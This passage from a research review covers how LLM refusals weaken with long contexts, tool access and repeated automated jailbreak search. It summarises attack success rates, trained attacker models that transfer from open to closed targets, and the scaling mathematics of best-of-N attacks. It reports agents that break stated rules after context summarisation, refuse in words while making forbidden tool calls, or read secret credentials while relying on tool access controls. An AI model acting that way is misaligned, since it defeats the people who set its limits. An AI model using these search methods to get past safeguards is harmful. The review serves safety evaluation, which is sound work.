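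The full attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 HarmBench requests to four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. However, a second model revised the prompts in response to the target's replies, so these rates reflect both long reasoning and automated search. On GPT-5-mini, the rates were 72%, 76% and 68% at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, but 50 requests are too few for these differences to show a clear trend. What a model reasons about probably matters at least as much as how long it reasons. Unlike deliberative alignment, this attack fills the reasoning with material irrelevant to safety.

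An attacker can also hide a harmful request by scattering fragments of it across a long context. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examines two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both refused every harmful request that appeared in one piece, so length alone did not weaken refusal. They refused less reliably when they had to assemble the request from fragments. The safety tuning also raised over-refusal from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and to 36.4% in the other.

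### Rules that disappear from the context

A long-running agent can fill its context window, so its software periodically replaces older material with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens to rules in that older material. Each agent received a rule, did a long series of ordinary tasks, and then got a request that would break the rule.

Across seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, no agent broke a rule while the full history remained in its context. After the history was summarized, agents broke a rule in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For five of the models, a judge also checked whether each summary had preserved the rule. Agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary had left it out, and never when the summary had kept it.

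Chen used GLM-5.1 to separate the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of context length. The model obeyed the rule throughout an unsummarised context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it received a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is strong evidence that deletion caused the violations, but 5,900 tokens is too short to tell whether the model would still obey the rule after 200,000.

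The effect depended heavily on the kind of rule.

| Rule | Rise in violations after a summary, in points |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Do not email anyone outside the company | 62 |
| Do not send status reports by email | 43 |
| Do not spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Use only the approved server region | 33 |
| Do not delete production data | 14 |
| Do not read a private login key | 10 |
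| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logging | 0 |

The first five are company rules that a model has no reason to follow unless someone states them, and violations of these rose by 50 points on average. The last four overlap with what safety training already teaches, and violations of these rose by only 6 points on average. Trained refusals therefore mostly held after the summary. This failure differs from a jailbreak because the summary dropped an instruction that existed only in the context.

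It is also simpler to fix. When the software copied the rule back into the context after each summary, which added about 47 tokens, violations returned to 0% in all seven models. Without that protection, an attacker who can plant text in the agent's material may be able to influence what the summary omits. On the company rules, one fixed version of such text produced no violations from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the most effective of several versions produced violations in 65% of runs.

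Other ways of shortening a context can weaken trained refusals even when there is no written rule to lose. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tests systems in which an encoder network replaces text with a more compact set of activations. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, compression lowered the refusal rate of Mistral-7B from 42.9% to 31.5%. This may be because the compressed input preserves the meaning of a request but not all of the features that refusal depends on.

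### Whether longer is less safe

A model that refuses less often in a longer context may still complete fewer harmful tasks, because length can also reduce its ability to carry them out. Suppose an agent refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes 90% of the rest, or 18% of the total. If a longer context cuts its refusal rate to 40% but the agent then completes only 10% of the tasks it accepts, it completes 6% of the total.

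A similar pattern appeared in the agent study. Grok 4 Fast refused less often with 200,000 tokens of padding, but its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful ones fell by about two-thirds, more than its extra refusals alone can explain. DeepSeek-V3.1, the exception, completed more of the harmful tasks with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, perhaps because it refused slightly less and kept most of its ability.

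The effect of padding also depended on its type and position. GPT-4.1-nano performed better with coherent text than with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast both lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task than after it. Results for one kind of padding in one position are therefore a poor guide to the general effect of length.

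The evidence that longer contexts weaken refusal is strongest where the added text works against refusal, as harmful examples did in older models and unrelated reasoning seems to do in some newer ones. Padding alone has both raised and lowered refusal rates, so length doesn't consistently make models less safe. However, some of the apparent safety at great length comes from models' inability to complete harmful tasks, and developers are trying to make models better at using long contexts. If they succeed without making refusal equally reliable, a drop in refusals like Grok 4 Fast's would lead to many more completed harmful tasks.

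## Matched experiments with and without tools

The agents in the long-context experiments had tools in every condition, so those results cannot show whether tools themselves weaken refusal. Testing that requires giving a model the same harmful request once with tools and once without. This is difficult because giving a model tools usually also changes its instructions, the length of its input and how testers recognise a refusal.

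### Early comparisons

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, each requiring two to eight tools. One task is to order a forged passport, and its harmless counterpart is to report a lost one. Hand-written checks give a harm score based on how much of the task the agent completes, and a separate judge labels refusals. Without any jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the public test tasks, GPT-4o 48.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%.

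A low refusal rate could mean that a model refuses little in any setting. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore rewrote many of the tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer in text, and compared refusal rates with and without a fixed jailbreak template.

| Model | Agent task | Chat version | Agent task, with template | Chat version, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
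| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

All four models refused the plain requests more often in chat. But the percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, in which case the difference for each Claude model would be only three tasks. The requests in the two settings were also similar, not identical. The larger differences with the template are harder to interpret because it had been tuned on an agent task, which may have made it less suitable for chat.

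Some developer interfaces can require a model to call a tool. This option cut Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate from 83.7% to 63.3%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 85.2% to 80.3%. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that it may work like prefilling, since the reply then starts with a tool call instead of a refusal. This explanation would fit the evidence for shallow alignment.

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, found a much larger gap. They tested 100 harmful tasks, each in a version for a chatbot and a version for an agent that operates a web browser. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. As browser agents, GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67%, but Claude 3 Opus attempted only 11% and Llama 3.1 405B only 10%.

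Two further tests suggest that neither long inputs nor tools alone generally explain the agents' higher compliance. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat request made little difference to compliance, except in Gemini 1.5. Compliance also rose little when the models received the browser tasks with dummy tools but without the rest of the agent software. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that safety training had covered tool calls, but not the combination of tools and long inputs that agents handle.

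Some of the gap between 12% and 74% may also come from the agents' extra chances to comply, as in the multi-turn attacks. The software ran each agent for up to ten steps, while a chatbot in this study had only one chance. In the logs, some agents refused several times in a row before they acted.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes two more comparisons with similar results. In one, a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the model on its own refused them all. In the other, putting models inside coding agents raised attack success rates by a factor of 1.6 on average.

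### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also refuse in its text and carry out the request anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for such cases in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They asked the models for protected data in fields such as medicine, finance and law, often using a known jailbreak technique. The study compares what a model writes with what it does. It cannot measure the effect of adding tools, because the models had tools in every run.

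With a neutral system prompt, Claude attempted no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. All six models sometimes refused in text but attempted a forbidden call in the same run. This mismatch was worst for GPT-5.2 when the system prompt encouraged tool use. In that condition, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The figure for Claude was 7%.

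The 79% is hard to interpret because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the final message, which came after all the tool calls. A model could have looked up the data and then declined to reveal it. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls, so a model may have written that it could not help because the software had just blocked its call.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gives cleaner evidence from open models. The models followed 33.6% of their harmful retrieval calls with a genuine written refusal in the same turn, before receiving any result from the tool.

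Tools might give a model a reason to comply. In one run in *Mind the GAP*, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning, but then tried to read four secret credentials on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. A model that can only write text has no such controls to rely on. Cartagena and Teixeira put 87% of Claude's unsafe runs in this category, but they used a keyword classifier and describe the percentages as approximate.

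Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, ran the same prompts with and without tools. Each prompt asked for a bank transfer, under a rule that limited transfers to $1,000 and prohibited splitting them to get around the limit. When Llama 3.1 70B could only answer in text, it never recommended breaking the rule. With tools, it broke or tried to break the rule in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed.

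The results for Mistral 7B are more mixed, with violation rates ranging from 0% to 76% when it had tools. The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but the results section reports that Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of cases. For requests framed as emergencies, its violation rate was 18% both with and without tools.

This is weak evidence about trained refusals, because the $1,000 limit, like the company rules in *Governance Decay*, existed only in the context. Also, a model without tools cannot transfer money, so "I cannot transfer $2,000" is true whether or not the model would respect the limit.

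### Five versions of each request

The most informative experiment is in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, by Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues at KU Leuven (2026). They gave harmful tasks from AgentHarm to eight open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. They kept each task's wording the same and changed the instructions and tools around it to make five versions.

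In the conversation version, the model had no tools and an instruction to answer in prose. The agentic version kept that instruction but added a system prompt for an autonomous agent, still without any tools. Two versions then made the tools visible while continuing to ask for prose. In one of these, the system prompt also told the model to call tools where possible, which conflicted with the request for prose. The last version provided the tools and told the model to use them. These are the refusal rates for six of the models:

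| Model | Conversation | Agentic wording, no tools | Tools visible | Tools visible, conflicting instructions | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
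| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Agentic wording alone changed refusal little, and its largest effects were increases of about 8 points. Visible tools lowered refusal in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points. Adding the conflicting instruction to act brought the total fall to between 16 and 84 points, of which visible tools accounted for 23% to 62%, depending on the model.

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-12B refused between 93% and 97% of requests in chat, so they would look equally safe in a chat test. When told to act, they refused 10%, 30% and 78% of the same requests, respectively.

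Rodríguez and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 250 requests to disclose someone's private information, which the system prompt prohibited. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% in conversation to 0.4% with tools. Gemma-4-12B's fell from 56.4% to 48.4%, and gpt-oss-20b's from 34.0% to 29.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Could something other than tools explain the fall?

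The scoring differed between settings. In conversation, a language model judged whether the reply was a refusal. With tools, the researchers checked whether the tested model had called a function that the harmful task required. When a second judge regraded 40 conversational replies from each model, it agreed with the original judge on 68% to 95% of them, depending on the model.

A more serious problem is that AgentHarm's tasks call for actions, so a model without tools has a reason to decline besides the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count a reply as a refusal if it cited only the lack of tools. But they did count refusals that gave no reason, and these made up 65% of Llama-3.1-8B's conversational replies to harmful requests. Under the same rule, the eight models refused between 23% and 61% of the harmless requests in conversation.

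A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B declines harmful requests for reasons unrelated to harm as often as it declines harmless ones, which is 31.7% of the time, and that these refusals are independent of those due to harm. The refusal rate due to harm would then be

1 − (1 − 0.941)/(1 − 0.317) ≈ 0.914,

or 91% instead of 94%. The same adjustment takes Gemma-4-12B from 93.5% to about 90%, which shrinks its fall from 15.5 points to about 12. The gap gets smaller but does not disappear.

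Scoring only the first reply can also miss later refusals, since a model may begin with a harmless-looking step and then refuse. Rodríguez and colleagues checked this by letting the models continue until they finished or refused. Most results changed little, but Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 7.5% to 31.6%, though on a slightly different set of tasks. This model had shown the largest fall in refusals, but it was also the worst at carrying out harmful tasks, meeting all of AgentHarm's criteria in only 6% of the runs where it called a harmful tool.

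Conflicting instructions explain only part of the fall in refusals, because refusals also fell in the version without the conflict. Separately, the instruction to act creates the kind of competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, because a model must disobey it to refuse. By contrast, a system prompt telling GPT-4o to refuse malicious requests raised its refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6% in the AgentHarm experiments.

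Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model that reasons first would refuse as often with tools as without. Gpt-oss-20b still reasoned before replying, and its refusal rate fell by 20 points with tools. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that asking a model to explain its plan before each action raised refusals from 48.9% to 61.7% for GPT-4o and from 85.2% to 93.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A general instruction to think step by step had almost no effect. Reasoning about the action itself may therefore help, but neither experiment is evidence that it closes the gap between refusal rates with and without tools.

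Refusal rates fell in the larger models too. In the Llama family, the larger model's rate fell less than the smaller one's, by 28 points compared with 84. But the larger model's rate fell more in the Qwen3 family, by 67 points compared with 43, and in the Gemma 4 family, by 27 compared with 16.

### How recognised harm leads to refusal

Rodríguez and colleagues then looked inside the models to see whether tools hide the harm or weaken the response to it. They computed a harmfulness direction from conversations, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal, and used it to rank the requests with tools. Depending on the model, it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, compared with 81% to 95% in conversation and 50% for guessing. Most of the information about harm was therefore still present in the models when they had tools.

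The change was in how strong the harm signal had to be before the model refused. The researchers defined the refusal threshold as the signal strength at which a model refuses half the time. If three harmful requests have signals of 3, 5 and 8, a model with a threshold of 2 will tend to refuse all three, while one with a threshold of 6 will tend to refuse only the last.

The threshold for refusal was higher with tools than in conversation. Among the third of harmful requests that the models represented as least harmful, refusal rates were between 43 and 98 percentage points lower with tools. For most models, the gap was much smaller among the requests they represented as most harmful.

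It is less certain that the signal represents harmfulness. The researchers measured it just before the reply begins, where Zhao and colleagues had found information about refusal rather than harm. The harmfulness and refusal directions were also nearly the same in most of these models. The finding that a given signal leads to fewer refusals with tools holds whatever the signal represents, but the claim that the model recognises the harm equally well requires the signal to represent harmfulness.

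The two settings also seem to rely on partly different neurons, the units of the feed-forward layers. Rodríguez and colleagues ranked neurons by how much more they contributed to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. They disabled the top neurons by replacing their activity with its average on harmless requests. In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, disabling enough of one setting's top neurons weakened the harm signal in that setting more than disabling the other setting's top neurons or comparable random ones.

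The pattern did not hold consistently for attention heads. It also failed in gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units. The experiment measured the strength of the harm signal, so it does not establish that disabling these neurons would change how often a model refuses.

### Refusals that break more easily

A request that a model refuses both with and without tools might still be easier to jailbreak in one of those settings. For each of seven models, Rodríguez and colleagues chose 8 to 12 such requests and optimised the input using a program with access to the model's weights, with the same search budget in both settings.

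| Model | Refusals broken, with tools | Refusals broken, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20% | 0% |

Tool-side refusals also tended to break sooner. For Llama-3.1-70B, half of the tool-side refusals broke within two steps of the search, while no conversational refusals broke before the budget ran out. The exact percentages mean little with so few requests per model, but the difference was in the same direction for all seven models.

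The search targeted a tool call in one setting and an agreeable opening in the other, and one of these may be easier to produce. The higher refusal threshold could also explain much of the result. If a request only just exceeds the threshold with tools but far exceeds it in conversation, a smaller change to the input will be enough to break the refusal with tools. The extra fragility may be another effect of the higher threshold rather than a separate weakness.

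A weaker refusal signal does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, found that tool behaviour did not match text refusals for up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. The refusal signal was weaker while the model chose an action in four of the five models examined, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the signal corrected only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, mostly by removing the call rather than making it safe.

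### Training, and evidence on frontier agents

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models decide what to write and which tools to call through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped what they write. The KU Leuven results on neurons are consistent with this but do not show which stage of training produced the difference.

*Before Retrieval Begins* tested whether refusals learned in text carry over to tool calls. It fine-tuned several open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. Some models then made fewer harmful tool calls, while their behaviour on the harmless tests stayed the same. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of calling the tool for harmless requests fell to 80.7%. Refusing in text and refusing to make tool calls therefore cannot be entirely separate processes,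 at least in these models, although the pilot used only one training run for each combination of model and method.

The comparisons of proprietary models in *AgentHarm* and by Kumar and colleagues date from 2024, and evidence on later models comes mainly from tests where tools are always present. GPT-5 still refused AgentHarm tasks at a very high rate in the padding experiments, so tools do not always make refusal rare. In *Mind the GAP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute its lead over the other models mainly to avoiding tools, and find that all six models were unsafe at similar rates in runs where they called at least one. But a model that refuses a request also makes no calls, so comparing only runs with tool calls leaves out many successful refusals.

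The system prompt mattered more for some of these models than for others. Claude made no forbidden call in 74% of runs when the prompt encouraged tool use and in 95% when it told the model to check that requests were authorised. GPT-5.2 made none in 16% and 73% of runs, respectively. The same model can therefore be fairly safe in one company's agent and unsafe in another's, depending on the system prompt.

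## Automated search: how success grows with the number of attempts

Programs ran many of the attacks in the earlier experiments, and some of the results depended heavily on how many attempts the program was allowed. An automated search needs a source of variation, a score, and a limit on the number of attempts. The variation comes from changing the prompt or from randomness in the target's replies. The score usually comes from a judge, and the program may use it only to decide when to stop or also to guide the next attempt.

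### Families of search

Gradient-guided methods use the target's weights. The best known, GCG (2023), calculates which changes to a piece of added text would make an affirmative reply more likely. PAIR, also from 2023, needs only text access to the target because a second model, the attacker, rewrites the prompt. TAP extends this to a tree search in which the attacker develops several rewrites at once and drops the unpromising branches.

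Best-of-N, from 2024, makes random changes to the surface form of a request until a judge reports a success, without learning from the replies. Trained attackers store what they learn in their weights, so they can write prompts for new requests without starting the search again.

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, compared several of these methods with a trained attacker of their own. Except for PAIR's standard version, each attack could draw 512 responses per request. These are the shares of 40 JailbreakBench requests on which each attack succeeded at least once:

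| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 60% | 82% | 80% |
| PAIR, standard budget | 20% | 57% | 47% |
| PAIR, 512 responses | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| Best-of-N | 72% | 60% | 57% |
| Jailbreak-R1, an earlier trained attacker | 68% | 88% | 78% |
| Limbach and colleagues' trained attacker | 80% | 97% | 90% |

At the same budget, Best-of-N beat GCG and PAIR on Llama but lost to both on the Qwen models, so a model's resistance to one kind of search poorly predicts its resistance to another. A larger budget alone raised PAIR's success rate by 18 to 28 points.

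Limbach and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that, for most attacks, with GCG among the few exceptions, later attempts are no more likely than earlier ones to produce a harmful response. If that is right, much of what looks like adaptation is repeated attempts, and the mathematics that describes Best-of-N also applies to many other attacks.

### The effect of repetition

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is again

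1 − (1 − p)^N.

Some requests are harder than others, so the expected success rate on a set of R requests is the average

ASR(N) = (1/R) × sum over requests i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^N].

For three requests with p equal to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, this gives:

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
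| 1,000 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 63% | 88% |

If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, a request will probably break within 1/p attempts. The average success rate keeps rising because the search breaks the easy requests first and the hard ones later. If all three requests had the average p of 3.7%, the success rate after 100 attempts would be about 98% instead of 58%.

A low success rate on one attempt is therefore weak evidence of what a persistent attacker can do. For example, one model might answer each of 100 harmful requests 1% of the time, while another always answers one of them and never answers the other 99. Both have a one-attempt success rate of 1%. After 100 attempts at every request, an attacker would get answers to about 63 requests from the first model but only one from the second.

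*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this with two defences for Gemma-2-9B. The first stopped 99.8% of attempts, but attacks still succeeded on 12 of 100 requests within 100 attempts per request. The second stopped 95.6% of attempts, and attacks succeeded on 10 requests. If attempts had been equally likely to succeed on every request, attacks would have succeeded on about 18 and 99 requests respectively, so the second defence's failures must have been concentrated on a few requests.

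Which attack works best can also depend on the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 HarmBench requests. Random changes to the text succeeded on fewer requests than a trained attacker after one attempt, but on more by the fifteenth. By 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained attacker on 75%.

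The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its sampling randomness switched off. The 100 responses were effectively one attempt, so they turned the randomness on and reran everything.

Even partial dependence between attempts can lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose half of all wordings of a request succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. Ten tries, each with a new randomly chosen wording, would succeed at least once 40% of the time, but ten tries with the same randomly chosen wording would do so only 33% of the time.

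A small test also tends to record no successes on the hardest requests. A request with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of not breaking in 100 attempts. A tester who then puts a success rate of zero into the formula will predict that the request never breaks, although 1,000 attempts would break it 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues' predictions made this way from 100 attempts per request were off by an average of 12 percentage points at 1,000 attempts. For the random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, for example, the prediction was 77% and the true figure was 93%. They reduced the average error to 1.7 points by fitting a smooth distribution to the difficulty of the requests, which allows for requests that are hard but not impossible.

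### Why growth can follow a power law

The researchers who introduced Best-of-N found that, for most of the models they tested, the average success rate followed a power law:

−ln ASR(N) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and type of attack. Once most requests have broken, the left side is roughly the share that have not. This is puzzling, because the formula for repeated attempts implies that the chance of failure on any single request falls exponentially, which is much faster.

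Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the spread of difficulty across requests. Let f(p) be the density of requests whose attempts succeed with probability p. The average failure rate after N attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp.

When N is large, only requests with a very small p still contribute, and for those (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) near zero, the integral becomes approximately

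C × Γ(b) × N^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for a given b. The result is a power law in N, although every request in the set is breaking exponentially.

The requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, so the shape of the curve depends on how many very hard requests there are. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of unbroken requests. An attacker who has failed on 20% of requests after 100 attempts would still be failing on 10% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000.

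Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of requests has a power-law tail of hard ones. They checked the explanation against the original Best-of-N data, which covered 159 HarmBench requests and versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. For every model, the failure rate on individual requests fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected.

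Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law. Its average success rate rose faster than any power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no tail of very hard requests. The explanation therefore covers this exception as well as the models that followed the power law. It is also not specific to refusals, since the same pattern appears when language models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

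### A trap model with no fixed power law

In *Escaping Alignment*, from September 2026, Marco Biroli argues that there is no fixed exponent b. The argument borrows from the physics of glasses, in which particles sit in traps and occasionally escape over a barrier. Here an escape is a harmful reply, with probability

p = e^(−α − η/T),

capped at 1. The baseline barrier α belongs to the request, η is an extra barrier that varies at random with each change to the prompt, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. With α = 2, η = 1 and T = 1, an attempt succeeds about 5% of the time.

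A request's effective barrier is −ln of the average p over all random changes to that request. In Biroli's model, effective barriers roughly follow a bell curve across requests. A bell curve has fewer extremely hard requests than a power-law tail would, so the share of requests still unbroken falls faster and faster as attempts accumulate, and the apparent exponent keeps rising.

Biroli tested this with 400 AdvBench requests on the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using up to 10,000 random changes per request. On the smaller model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the number of attempts succeeds on about 7% of the requests that have failed so far when the exponent is 0.1, and on 75% of them when it is 2.

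The trap model, when fitted to results from at most 100 changes per request, predicted the share of requests still unbroken at larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2 on both language models. Feng and colleagues' distribution, which does imply a fixed power law, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli attributes this apparent change to the limited number of requests in the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have broken, the average unbroken share is simply

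(1 − p_min)^N / R,

where p_min is the success probability for that request. This is an exponential whatever the wider distribution of difficulty looks like. In the example with three requests, it sets in before 1,000 attempts, when only the request with p = 0.001 is likely to be unbroken.

To check this, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the results, which happened later in larger subsets. This is good evidence that the change comes from the test set, at least in these data. The same effect might explain the Llama 3 8B result in the 2025 study, where the attacker may have succeeded on all the hard requests in the set of 159 before using all the available attempts.

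Both accounts explain the growth of success by differences in difficulty between requests, and Schaeffer and colleagues' proofs remain correct. They disagree about how many extremely hard requests there are, which is difficult to measure because a request with p = 0.00001 looks impossible in a test of 1,000 attempts. A slowly rising exponent can also look constant over a limited range. On the smaller Qwen model, the trap model and Feng and colleagues' distribution were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The choice between them may matter little for forecasts within that range, but a fixed power law could badly underestimate the success of an attacker who makes many more attempts.

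The evidence for the trap model comes from five open language models with 3 to 9 billion weights. Most of the experiments added noise directly to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the language model, which users of a chat service cannot do. In a smaller test with altered characters, the trap model still fitted the results, though with different constants. The trap model does not cover GCG, PAIR or other searches that use earlier results to choose the next attempt.

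### Attackers that learn

If a search does learn, the probability of success changes between attempts, and extrapolating from early attempts can greatly underestimate it. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) selected four requests about explosives and illegal drugs on which an attacker model without training on these requests had failed in all 5,120 attempts against gpt-oss-120b. That many failures would normally put p below about 0.06%. After they trained an attacker on each request, it succeeded on between 26% and 61% of single attempts, averaged over three training runs.

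The attackers were trained on easier versions of the target before the original, a method that requires access to the target's weights. Training directly against the original failed on three of the four requests because nearly every early attempt scored zero, which left the attacker nothing to learn from. A model that refuses almost everything is therefore harder to break by search as well as by repetition, but this protection is weaker if the attacker can first train on an easier target.

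Training an attacker is more worthwhile if the attacker also works on requests and models it wasn't trained on. Burzyński and colleagues tested this only for requests, training attackers on eight and testing them on 39 others against the same target model. Their method succeeded on 44% of single attempts against Gemma 4 31B and 54% against gpt-oss-120b. Another training method succeeded on 60% and 63%, respectively, even though it had mostly failed when trained on a single hard request.

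Limbach and colleagues tested their attackers on unseen models and new requests. The attackers worked well on models about as robust as the one they had trained on, but less well when the two models differed greatly in robustness. Attackers trained on weak models were ineffective against strong ones. More surprisingly, attackers trained on strong models also lost some of their effectiveness against weak ones. The attackers seem to learn how to get past a particular level of defence, rather than a general skill that also works on all weaker models.

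In one case, transfer worked better than training on the target. The target was GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with an additional content filter. An attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests within 128 attempts, compared with 85.0% for an attacker trained on GLM itself. The difference is small, but Limbach and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the attacker trained on Qwen had more successes to learn from because Qwen is less robust.

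An attacker can therefore do much of the search on an open model and send relatively few prompts to the target. It is less clear how well this would work against the most robust closed models, because there may be no open model of similar robustness to practise on.

### What limits a search in practice

The cost of training an attacker seems to be a weak barrier. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $50 per run for a single request and about $200 per run for several. With repetition, each further gain in success rate can take more attempts, because the remaining requests are the hardest. With an exponent of 0.3, halving the number of unbroken requests takes ten times as many attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, random text changes needed 484 attempts per request to reach a 95% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B.

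An attacker of a hosted model also risks losing access. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during their preliminary experiments, although they had a research access grant for red-teaming. They left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons and used GLM instead. This is only one case, but it shows that a provider can stop a search that would have continued on a model running on the attacker's own computer. Published results may therefore underrepresent the models whose providers enforce their rules most strictly.

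A ban helps more the earlier it comes. In the example with three requests, stopping the attacker after 50 attempts at each would hold the average success rate to 48%, compared with 88% after 1,000. This would work well against the hardest request but make little difference to the easiest. A rate limit that lets the attacker resume later only delays the attempts, though it gives the provider more time to notice them. The studies of repeated sampling report success by number of attempts rather than by days or accounts, so they offer little guidance on how much bans and rate limits help.

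Noisy judges limit both the attacker and anyone measuring the attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to have broken on 63% of requests after 100 attempts per request and 99% after 512.

Human checks suggest that false positives from automated judges are a serious problem. In *Escaping Alignment*, the main automated judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. When Biroli audited a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts, only 14% of the main judge's positives were harmful, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's. The trap model still extrapolated well with the stricter labels, so the finding about the shape of the curve is more robust to judge error than the success rates are. Under the strictest labels, one of the models never gave an unsafe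 response to about a tenth of the 400 requests.

In Limbach and colleagues' human evaluation, automated judging had overstated success rates by as much as 213%. They corrected for this by estimating the judge's precision q, the share of its positives that are truly harmful. If the judge flags K responses to a request, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is

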